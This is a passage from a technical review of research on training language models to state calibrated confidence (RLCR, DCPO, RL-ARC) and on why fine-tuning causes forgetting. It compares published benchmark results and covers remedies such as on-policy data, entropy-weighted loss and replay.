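Ma and colleagues chose λ = 0.5, so if two of eight responses are right, the target is 62.5% for a right response and 12.5% for a wrong one. The group's success rate makes the target less noisy, and the response's own result teaches the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target.

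The absolute difference is not a proper score. If the model in this example can't tell which of its responses are right, three quarters of them have a target of 12.5%, so it does best by always stating 12.5%, although its true chance of being right is 25%. This follows from the formula, though the paper doesn't discuss it. If the whole response shared the reward, this flaw could also distort the answers, but the mask largely prevents that because a wrong answer gets no reward for being easy to score.

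But the mask does not isolate the answers completely, because the confidence updates still change shared weights.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. Their headline result is that on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, RLCR got 32.8% right and RLVR 40.0%. DCPO got 41.6%. But they tested the RLVR model both with and without a prompt asking for its confidence, and the choice matters:

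| Accuracy (%) | RLVR, no confidence prompt | RLVR, confidence prompt | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 60.5 |
| Average | 60.4 | 57.4 | 56.5 |

The RLVR model's average accuracy fell by 3 points when the prompt asked for a confidence, probably because the model had never seen that prompt in training. RLCR averaged 0.9 points below RLVR when both were given this prompt, though it scored higher on three of the five tests. It averaged 3.9 points below RLVR without the prompt. DCPO's average accuracy was 60.8%, matching RLVR without the prompt. Its average ECE was 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139.

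Developers who need a stated confidence have to ask the model for one, so they should compare the models with that prompt included. Developers who are still deciding whether to offer confidence should also account for any accuracy lost by adding the prompt.

Accuracy was also lower with RLCR on programming tasks and for models other than Qwen3 8B. On three sets of programming tasks, average accuracy was 51.4% with RLVR, 48.2% with RLCR and 51.5% with DCPO. Ma and colleagues also trained two other models on mathematics. For Qwen3 14B, the averages over the same five tests were 64.3%, 59.8% and 64.5%. Llama 3.1 8B got 36.3% of MATH-500 right with RLVR, 28.8% with RLCR and 36.5% with DCPO. MATH-500 has 500 questions, so a gap of 7.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Ma and colleagues give only one RLVR result for each of these comparisons, so the prompt's effect on accuracy may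 account for part of the gap.

### Which part of DCPO protects accuracy

Ma and colleagues then removed one part of DCPO at a time and measured the average over the five mathematics tests:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| Target uses only the group's success rate | 60.5 | 0.209 |
| Target uses only the response's own result | 58.7 | 0.138 |
| No separation of answer and confidence | 57.3 | 0.258 |
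| Off-policy calibration | 56.3 | 0.223 |

Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error. This is the most direct evidence that sharing one reward across the whole response makes the answers worse, and it does not depend on the paper's proof of a gradient conflict.

The largest loss came from off-policy calibration, in which the model learns confidence from responses its current version did not write. Ma and colleagues suggest this training disturbs reasoning the model has already learned.

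The size of these effects is less certain. Removing the group's success rate changed only the target for the confidence tokens, yet accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Either the confidence updates changed the answers through the shared weights, or accuracy varies by roughly two points between runs. If it varies that much, the 3.5-point effect is suggestive but not conclusive.

### The same model with a different result

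*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, published in September 2026, compared the same methods on the same model, Qwen3 8B, with training problems from the same collection. In this comparison, RLCR was slightly more accurate than RLVR:

| | Starting model | RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mathematics datasets, accuracy (%) | 59.3 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
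| Eight mathematics datasets, ECE | 0.344 | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| AIME 2024, accuracy (%) | 48.2 | 52.9 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| Eight other datasets, accuracy (%) | 45.4 | 43.9 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Eight other datasets, ECE | 0.469 | 0.515 | 0.312 | 0.324 |

On AIME 2024, RLCR was 7 points behind RLVR in one project and almost 7 points ahead in the other. The test has only 30 questions, and Ma and colleagues sampled four responses to each, so their gap amounts to about nine answers out of 120. The standard error of the difference could be as high as 6 points from resampling alone. The September comparison used 32 responses per question, which lowers that upper limit to about 2 points. Its gap therefore probably reflects a real difference between the two trained models, but another training run might not reproduce it.

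These few questions also strongly affect the averages, because both projects weight every dataset equally. The 60 AIME questions make up two fifths of Ma and colleagues' average, while the 500 questions in MATH-500 make up one fifth. In the September comparison, more than two thirds of RLCR's lead came from AIME 2024. On the other seven mathematics datasets, RLCR was ahead by only 0.4 points on average. Repeating the RLCR training with three random seeds gave a mean of 65.5% and a standard deviation of 0.7, so its 1.2-point lead over a single RLVR run is best read as a tie.

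The prompt explains more of the disagreement. In the September comparison, the RLVR model also had to state its confidence. In Ma and colleagues' results, RLCR averages 0.9 points below RLVR with the confidence prompt and 3.9 points below without it. In the other project, RLCR averages 1.2 points above RLVR.

Training also differed in the maximum response length, which was 3,000 tokens for Ma and colleagues and 8,192 for the September project. The longer limit probably helps explain why the starting model answered 48% of AIME 2024 problems correctly in the September project but only 26% to 28% in Ma and colleagues' tests. When many responses reach the limit, accuracy depends partly on how briefly the model reasons, and a confidence reward may change the length of its reasoning.

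The September project also trained RLCR and DCPO with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. All-wrong groups can drive RLCR's confidence towards zero and so weaken its incentive to answer correctly. This may explain why RLCR kept its accuracy in the September project, and why Ma and colleagues saw its confidence collapse towards extreme values. Nobody has tested this explanation, but two RLCR runs, one with the filter and one without, would be enough to do so.

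In the September comparison, out-of-domain accuracy fell as far with RLVR, which has no confidence reward, as with RLCR and DCPO, so the confidence reward did not cause the fall. The fall came from LiveBench's reasoning questions, where accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 29.3% with RLVR, 31.8% with RLCR and 31.1% with DCPO. On the other seven datasets, all three trained models beat the starting model by about 1.5 points. LiveBench has its own grading rules for each kind of question, so a change in answer format could be responsible, but the models may also have become worse at reasoning.

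### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep a single reward for the whole response but ask the model for two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. They subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward. The penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and to the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

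The reward therefore treats confident reasoning that leads to a wrong answer as an additional error. This counteracts overconfidence, but it also rewards some underconfidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The penalty also doesn't remove RLCR's weakness at low confidence, since right and wrong answers still receive the same reward when both confidences are zero.

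Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics datasets:

| Model | Accuracy (%): start / RLVR / RLCR / RL-ARC | ECE: RLVR / RLCR / RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.2 / 56.9 / 54.8 / 56.5 | 0.40 / 0.22 / 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.6 / 66.6 / 66.0 / 66.1 | 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.15 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 33.2 / 59.5 / 52.1 / 56.7 | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.25 |

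RL-ARC was more accurate than RLCR on all three models, though only slightly on Qwen3 8B. RLCR's loss of 7.4 points on the Llama model is the largest in any of these mathematics averages. Half of the six datasets are small competitions, so chance could have enlarged the loss, but RLCR also did badly on Ma and colleagues' Llama model. RLCR may suit some model families better than others, perhaps because they differ in how they state confidence before this training.

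An ablation on out-of-domain questions does not clearly show which part of the penalty helps. Qwen2.5 7B got 46.0% right with neither part, 47.1% with only the part for wrong answers, 47.5% with only the part for right answers, and 47.3% with both. Differences this small could easily come from the random seed.

### Training the probability of a decision

A system that sorts content into "safe" and "unsafe" may need a confidence score without having to write one out. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied this case at Amazon in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They measured confidence as the probability of the decision token, the single word or letter that gives the model's choice.

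They first showed why rewarding whole responses can't calibrate this probability. They sampled 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models, and the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of them. The samples contained almost no cautious responses for reinforcement learning to make more likely.

This happens because the model has already decided by the time it reaches that token. Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The token's probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, which is only weak evidence that the option is right.

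They therefore trained the decision token directly, using an ordinary prediction loss with a small weight, while the other tokens received the usual correctness reward. The target is 100% for the chosen option if the decision is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The chosen option's target is never lower than any other option's, so the loss does not teach the model to contradict its own reasoning.

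This target leaves the model somewhat overconfident. If a model is right 80% of the time on a choice between two options, the target is 100% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, so the best single probability to report is 90%. Lower targets for wrong decisions would correct the overconfidence but could make the model switch to an option its reasoning does not support.

Yaldiz and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples each of commonsense questions and content moderation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy differed from that of RLVR by −2.7 to +2.5 points. The average difference was −0.5 points on the two training datasets and +1.1 on two others. Average ECE on the training datasets fell from 0.150 to 0.104.

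Supervised fine-tuning on the decision alone, without reasoning, gave a much better average ECE of 0.058. But its accuracy was 2.8 points below RLVR's, so it missed more of the potential accuracy gain. Much of that gap is probably due to the missing reasoning rather than any conflict between calibration and accuracy.

### The methods side by side

The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points. "Start" is the change from the starting model, and "RLVR" is the difference from training on correctness alone. For Ma and colleagues, the ranges depend on whether the comparison model had the confidence prompt.

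| Method | Experiment | Trained task: start | Trained task: RLVR | Other tasks: start | Other tasks: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | +22.4 | −0.9 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| RLCR | Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | +16.6 | −0.2 | +3.1 | −1.6 |
| RLCR | Ma and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | +7.5 to +10.1 | −3.9 to −0.9 | – | – |
| RLCR | *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | +6.0 | +1.2 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
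| RLCR | Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | +15.6 | −1.6 | −1.8 | +4.1 |
| RLCR | Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | +13.6 | −2.0 | +2.5 | −1.6 |
| RLCR | Lee and Lee, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | +10.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +3.8 |
| RLCR | Lee and Lee, Llama 8B, mathematics | +18.8 | −7.4 | −3.8 | +1.7 |
| DCPO | Ma and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | +11.8 to +14.4 | +0.4 to +3.4 | – | – |
| DCPO | *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | +5.4 | +0.5 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
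| RL-ARC | Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | +16.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| RL-ARC | Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | +15.3 | −0.3 | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| RL-ARC | Lee and Lee, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | +10.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +4.4 |
| RL-ARC | Lee and Lee, Llama 8B, mathematics | +23.5 | −2.8 | −2.7 | +2.8 |
| Decision-token loss | Yaldiz and colleagues, three Qwen3 models, decisions | +6.5 | −0.5 | +6.0 | +1.1 |

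Every method left the model more accurate on its trained task than it was at the start. RLCR usually scored 0 to 2 points lower than RLVR, but the gap was much larger on one Llama model. DCPO showed no such loss in either project, which makes it the safest choice on current evidence, although both projects trained it on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

Adding a confidence reward more often raised than lowered accuracy on tasks other than the one used for training. In two separate projects with Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR did better than RLVR on other tasks after training on HotpotQA, but 1.6 points worse after training on mathematics. RLVR on HotpotQA may teach habits that suit only short factual questions, and a confidence reward may weaken those habits. Where accuracy on other tasks fell below the starting model's, RLVR alone had usually caused a similar or larger fall.

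Damani et al., Ma et al. and Yaldiz et al. all trained without a KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point, and they trained each model on a single kind of task. So neither replay nor an explicit restraint on the weights explains why the accuracy losses were small.

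## Why narrow fine-tuning makes a model forget

In experiments by Damani and colleagues, RLCR left models more accurate on other tasks than they were before training, except when a supervised warm-up came first. They added the warm-up to get more specific analyses from their mathematics model, which had been writing generic ones about its own uncertainty. They had the base model solve 500 problems, asked DeepSeek-R1 to write an analysis of each solution, and fine-tuned the base model on the solutions and analyses together. Then they ran RLCR as before.

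On mathematics, the warm-up hardly changed accuracy (72.2%, against 72.7% without it) and slightly improved calibration. These are the accuracies (%) on other tasks:

| Test | Starting model | RLCR | Warm-up, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 13.5 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6 | 90.1 | 77.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5 | 43.3 | 32.6 |
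| HotpotQA | 39.7 | 48.3 | 41.6 |
| Average | 47.8 | 50.9 | 43.8 |

Damani and colleagues first suspected catastrophic forgetting. When they read the responses, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. All the problems in the reinforcement learning stage had numerical answers, so the model had probably learned that an answer is a number. After they added a line to the prompt telling it not to write numbers when the question had nothing to do with mathematics, average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 49.8%, above the starting model's.

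Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit that a prompt could reverse. This fits the results by test, since the largest gaps are on CommonsenseQA and GPQA, multiple-choice tests where a stray number is almost certain to be wrong. The model without the warm-up trained on the same numerical problems but did not pick up the habit, so the warm-up probably made the model more prone to it. The remaining gap of 1.1 points may be real forgetting. The true gap may also be larger, because the extra line might have improved the other models' scores too.

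### How an update on one task changes another

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how training on one example can worsen its answer on another. Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned the weights (1, 1), which exactly fit an old example with inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2. A developer now trains it on a new example with inputs (1, 0) and a target of 3.

Since the second input is zero, w₂ has no effect on the new answer and receives zero gradient. Training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The new answer is now right, but the old one has gone from 2 to 4. The weights (3, −1) would fit both examples, so the two tasks do not conflict. The model forgets because training on the new example alone cannot change w₂.

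The damage also grows faster than the change in the weights. If w₁ moves by d, the old answer is wrong by d and its squared error is d². The same is roughly true of a large network that already does an old task as well as it can. The gradient of the old loss is then zero, and a small change Δ in the weights raises that loss by about

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Halving every weight change cuts the damage to a quarter. This is one reason why a lower learning rate can protect old abilities, provided that the model doesn't simply train for longer and end up in the same place.

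The formula also shows why the size of the weight change is a poor guide to forgetting. A small change in a direction the old task is sensitive to can do far more harm than a large change in a direction the task doesn't use.

### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a better predictor of forgetting. They trained many copies of Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. Some copies were trained with SFT, mostly on examples written by stronger models, and others with GRPO without a KL penalty. They also varied settings such as the learning rate, then tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks.

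The GRPO models improved on the new task and lost almost no performance on other tasks. The SFT models lost more performance on other tasks as they improved on the new one, and the loss was steepest for mathematics. SFT showed the same trade-off on chemistry at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, although Harmon and colleagues found that larger models tended to forget less.

The difference went beyond answer format. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the original and trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score that is 1 when the representations match. At similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after SFT.

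To compare possible predictors, they needed hundreds of training runs, so they used a small image network. It first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as right for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that each quantity explained:

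| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Hidden activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, by total size | 0.34 |
| Weights, adjusted for how sensitive the old task is to each | 0.58 |

The link also appeared in single training steps. Steps with a larger KL change tended to align more closely with the direction that raised the loss on clothing. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. A developer can measure it on the new task's questions, without any of the data the model might be forgetting.

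Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a sum with "4" half the time and "four" 30% of the time, and is wrong the other 20%. Training that only removes the wrong answers leaves "4" at 62.5% and "four" at 37.5%, a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original. Training on examples that always say "four" gives a divergence of 1.20. Both models are always right, but the second has changed much more. (These values average over the trained model's answers. The predictor in the table averages over the original model's.)

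Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct model closest to the original, under assumptions that real networks do not generally satisfy. In a more persuasive test on the digits, they calculated the labels that were always right and as close as possible to the network's original predictions, then used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so what it learned to output mattered more than the training algorithm.

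### Whose responses the model learns from

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. The SFT examples were correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points:

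| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Chen and colleagues tested which difference between GRPO and SFT explains why GRPO causes less forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison within a group, learned less but also forgot little. By elimination, Chen and colleagues attributed the effect to on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues came to the same view after comparing four methods on chemistry. The two that used on-policy data caused little forgetting, whether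 or not they also penalized wrong answers.

Fine-tuning a model on its own responses is not enough to prevent forgetting if they were all collected before training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct responses collected this way, and the smaller models still lost between 3 and 35 points on other tasks. By the second epoch, training has changed the model, so those responses come from an earlier version of it. When Chen and colleagues collected new responses at the start of each epoch, the Qwen models matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

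The learning rate also affected forgetting. At 10⁻⁴, fine-tuning on the model's own earlier responses taught the task well but caused severe forgetting. At 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less but never learned the task as well, even after ten epochs instead of two. In Cacioli's experiments, a lower rate likewise protected accuracy on TriviaQA but changed confidence less.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in Chen and colleagues' experiments than *RL's Razor* suggests. Across their smaller models, the correlation was 0.52. After fine-tuning on its own earlier responses, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 3 points with a divergence of 25 when the task was IFEval, but 14 points with a divergence of 3 when the task was MMLU. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, and values from different tasks are hard to compare because the responses differ in length. KL divergence looks useful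 as a warning sign within one task, but not for setting a single safe limit for every task.

### When supervised training forgets less

SFT does not always cause forgetting. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, using LoRA in every run. A mild SFT run raised GSM8K accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2% and MMLU from 43.6% to 44.4%. A harsher run, with five epochs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, lowered GSM8K to 42.0% and MMLU to 36.4%. Reinforcement learning reached 47.2% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MMLU, so it improved GSM8K less than mild SFT and preserved MMLU no better. The model is tiny and each result comes from one run, but the two SFT runs differ too much to predict forgetting just from knowing that a model was trained with SFT.

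Reinforcement learning can also forget. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics. They used GRPO on 48,000 problems, or SFT on 40,000 solutions by Qwen3 32B, and tested the models on 18 benchmarks. This is a selection of the scores, each for the starting model, SFT and GRPO:

| Test | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
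| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 / 63.0 / 33.1 | 25.9 / 31.4 / 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 / 56.1 / 47.3 | 38.1 / 32.8 / 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 / 18.8 / 35.3 | 30.5 / 8.9 / 30.8 |
| Tool use | 30.9 / 4.1 / 22.7 | 43.3 / 9.3 / 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 / 22.0 / 59.6 | 69.3 / 23.9 / 68.1 |
| HaluEval (recognizing false statements) | 35.8 / 0.0 / 29.1 | 61.2 / 0.0 / 60.2 |

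GRPO lowered Qwen's scores by 8 points on tool use and 7 on IFEval. SFT scored 9 points higher than GRPO on GPQA-Diamond but far lower on most other tests outside mathematics.

Part of that gap is doubtful. A score of exactly zero on HaluEval suggests that the scoring program could not find the answers, since even a guessing model would get some right. The learning rate for SFT was also 50 times that for GRPO, and Qwen gained 49 points on AIME 2024 from SFT and 19 from GRPO. *RL's Razor* is fairer in this respect because it compares models that learned the new task equally well.

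Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the strategies a model uses to solve problems. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those in the examples. Either method causes forgetting when another task needs a strategy that training has suppressed. They also compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after GRPO. With 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

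This would also explain why SFT harmed Gemma more widely than Qwen. After SFT, Gemma did worse on every test outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on a few. The training examples came from a Qwen model, whose strategies are probably closer to those of another Qwen model than to Gemma's.

### Tokens that contradict a confident model

An example written by another model contains many tokens that the model being trained would have chosen anyway. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that most forgetting comes from a small group of the remaining tokens, which they call confident conflicts. At these tokens, the model is almost certain what comes next, but the example contains a different token.

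The ordinary loss does not single them out. Suppose the model gives the example's token a probability of 1%. The loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, whether the model gives 98% to one other token or spreads the remaining 99% evenly over 99 tokens. But in the first case, the update has to lower a single strong preference as well as raise the new token's probability. Entropy distinguishes the two cases because it is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread out.

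Diao and colleagues first left out of the loss all tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting. They then developed a milder method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), which multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They trained three models on 19,000 mathematics solutions by a larger Qwen model and tested them on mathematics and on three general benchmarks. Each cell gives the average score before training, after SFT and after EAFT:

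| Model | Mathematics | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 76.5 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 | 84.8 / 81.6 / 83.7 |
| GLM4 9B | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 | 76.6 / 70.6 / 72.7 |

EAFT prevented about four fifths of the loss of general ability in the smallest model but only a third in GLM4, so confident conflicts do not seem to explain all forgetting. Ignoring tokens can also reduce forgetting because the model learns less. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the mathematics score fell to 65.6, below the model's starting score.

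Adding a KL penalty to SFT was less reliable. In Qwen3 4B, it reduced the drop in the general score. In Qwen2.5 32B, it cut the mathematics score from 66.5 to 53.6 and left the general score slightly lower than after plain SFT. So even if a large KL divergence is a sign of forgetting, penalizing it does not always help.

Diao and colleagues warn that EAFT also preserves a model's confident mistakes, which is a drawback for calibration training. An overconfident model that nearly always writes 95% has very low entropy at the confidence position. EAFT would therefore give almost no weight to a contradicting label of 25%, even though the training is meant to correct that overconfidence. A developer could apply EAFT to the reasoning and the answer and keep the full loss on the confidence, but none of these experiments tested this.

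### What LoRA protects

Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model, which is useful if the model needs its new skill only some of the time. But LoRA does not prevent forgetting while the adapter is in use.

The smallest adapter has rank 1. For an input x, it adds b(a · x) to a layer's output, where a and b are learned vectors. Only inputs at right angles to a are unaffected. The update in the two-weight example, which changed only w₁, has rank 1, and it still doubled the old answer. A low rank limits how many directions an update can use, but not how large the update is in each direction or how many other tasks depend on those directions.

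In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on questions from the US medical licensing exam to study the effect of LoRA rank. They measured forgetting separately on each of the 57 MMLU subjects and found that rank had the dominant effect. With a common rank of 16 and 500 training steps, the model still had a forgetting score of 0.352, which replay reduced.

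They propose that low-capacity adapters cause similar forgetting in every subject, while with higher-capacity adapters, forgetting depends on how closely a subject relates to the training data. If so, a small adapter trained on medical questions could harm performance on history questions as much as on biology questions. The evidence comes from one model and one training set, but two other experiments also show that adapters don't always prevent forgetting. Nie's harsh run used a rank of 64, and Gemma 3 4B lost about 7.5 points on TriviaQA after confidence training with a rank of 16.

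### What this suggests for confidence data

Among these studies of forgetting, only the RLCR warm-up trained models to state their confidence, so applying the other findings to confidence data is an inference.

Learning to write a confidence label of only a few tokens can produce a large KL divergence without changing any answer. Suppose that, on a question it usually gets wrong, a model writes "95%" with a probability of 99% and "5%" with a probability of 1%. After training, it writes "5%" with a probability of 95% and "95%" with a probability of 5%. The KL divergence from the original model to the trained one at that position is 2.9 nats, which comes entirely from a change the developer wanted. A developer who uses KL divergence as a warning sign should therefore measure it on the reasoning and the answer, not the confidence label.

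If the loss also covers the reasoning and the answer, training on them is probably riskier than training on the confidence label itself. A response by another model may contain many confident conflicts. The model's own responses are safer, but Chen and colleagues' results show that they go out of date as training proceeds. In DCPO, too, the largest loss of accuracy came from teaching confidence on responses that the current model had not written.

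This may be part of what happened to Gemma 3 4B. It was trained for three epochs on the original model's answers, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Chen and colleagues saw severe forgetting in a similar setup at 10⁻⁴. The comparison is loose because Gemma was trained with LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate, and its measured loss was on the trained task.

RLCR without a warm-up avoids most of these risks because the model writes its own responses throughout. When Damani and colleagues used it to train two other models on HotpotQA, average accuracy on six other datasets rose from 47.8% to 49.3% for OLMo 2 7B and from 62.8% to 65.6% for Qwen3 8B.

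The warm-up only partly fits this account. The model wrote the solutions itself and DeepSeek-R1 wrote only the analyses, yet the fault appeared in the final answers. Two further runs could help locate the cause. One would repeat the warm-up with analyses written by the model itself, to test whether DeepSeek-R1's text caused the fault. The other would keep DeepSeek-R1's analyses and add problems with non-numerical answers to the reinforcement learning stage. Damani and colleagues expect more varied training data to help but have not tested it.

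## Replay of earlier data during fine-tuning

In the two-weight model, training on the new example alone spoiled the old answer because nothing in the data could change w₂. Replay puts the old example back into the training. If r is the replay share, the loss becomes

(1 − r) × (loss on new data) + r × (loss on old data)

With squared errors, the two examples give

(1 − r)(w₁ − 3)² + r(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

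For any r between 0 and 1, only the weights (3, −1) bring this to zero, so even a tiny share of replayed data moves the model towards weights that get both answers right. But a small share works slowly. Under plain gradient descent, correcting the old answer takes about 7 times as long as learning the new one when r = 20%, and about 100 times as long when r = 1%. For much of that time at r = 1%, the old answer is nearly as wrong as it would be without replay, so a short run can end before a small share has had much effect.

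Some papers write the loss as (loss on new data) + λ × (loss on old data). This is the same loss apart from a constant factor, with r = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.25 gives the old data 20% of the weight. Replay's weight in the loss can differ from its share of the data, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable. In one experiment described below, replay had 20% of the weight but made up half of the examples and about 90% of the tokens.

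### Sources of old data

The obvious source of replay data is the data the model was first trained on. Few developers of open models release it, so anyone else who fine-tunes the model usually needs a substitute. Similar open text, such as a public collection of web pages, is plentiful and easy to obtain, but it differs in style and content from the original data.

The model can also write its own replay text before the new training begins. This is harder with an instruction-tuned model, which normally writes only in reply to a request. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave such a model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced texts like the opening of a medical paper or a Python program. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave it the marker that opens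 a user's turn, so that it wrote the request itself. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, took requests from a public collection and had the model answer them.

Two methods have "replay" in their names but don't train on old data. *Logits Replay + MoClip* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains on new-task text and computes the loss only over the correct token and the tokens to which the model already gave high probability. The "calibration replay" in *Continual Calibration* (2026) stores examples from each task to update an uncertainty threshold and adds nothing to the training.

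### Replay and the KL penalty

Replay adds earlier data to the text the model trains on. A KL penalty changes the training objective by penalizing the model for departing from the probabilities that the original model assigned. A developer can use either alone or apply the penalty to the replayed text.

Suppose the original model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40% at some point in a replayed text, and the next word is "large". Training on the ordinary loss raises the probability of "large", even though the model has forgotten nothing. The KL penalty is zero until the probabilities move away from 60% and 40%.

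If the original model wrote the text, the next word is "large" 40% of the time and "big" 60%, so the ordinary loss's updates cancel out on average. Marek and colleagues show that the two losses have the same expected gradient in this case, although the ordinary loss is noisier. If another author wrote the text, the updates don't cancel out, and the model drifts towards that author's habits.

The penalty requires an extra pass through the original model. With LoRA, a developer can get the original probabilities by switching off the adapter, without holding a second copy of the model in memory.

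### The 1% rule

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much replay a base model needs when the original data is available. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and computer code. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the replay share from 0 to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They evaluated each run at the point where its loss on held-out new text was lowest, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the pretraining data.

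This formula predicted the loss on pretraining data after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

loss after = loss before + A Dᵝ / ((1 + Br)N)ᵅ + E

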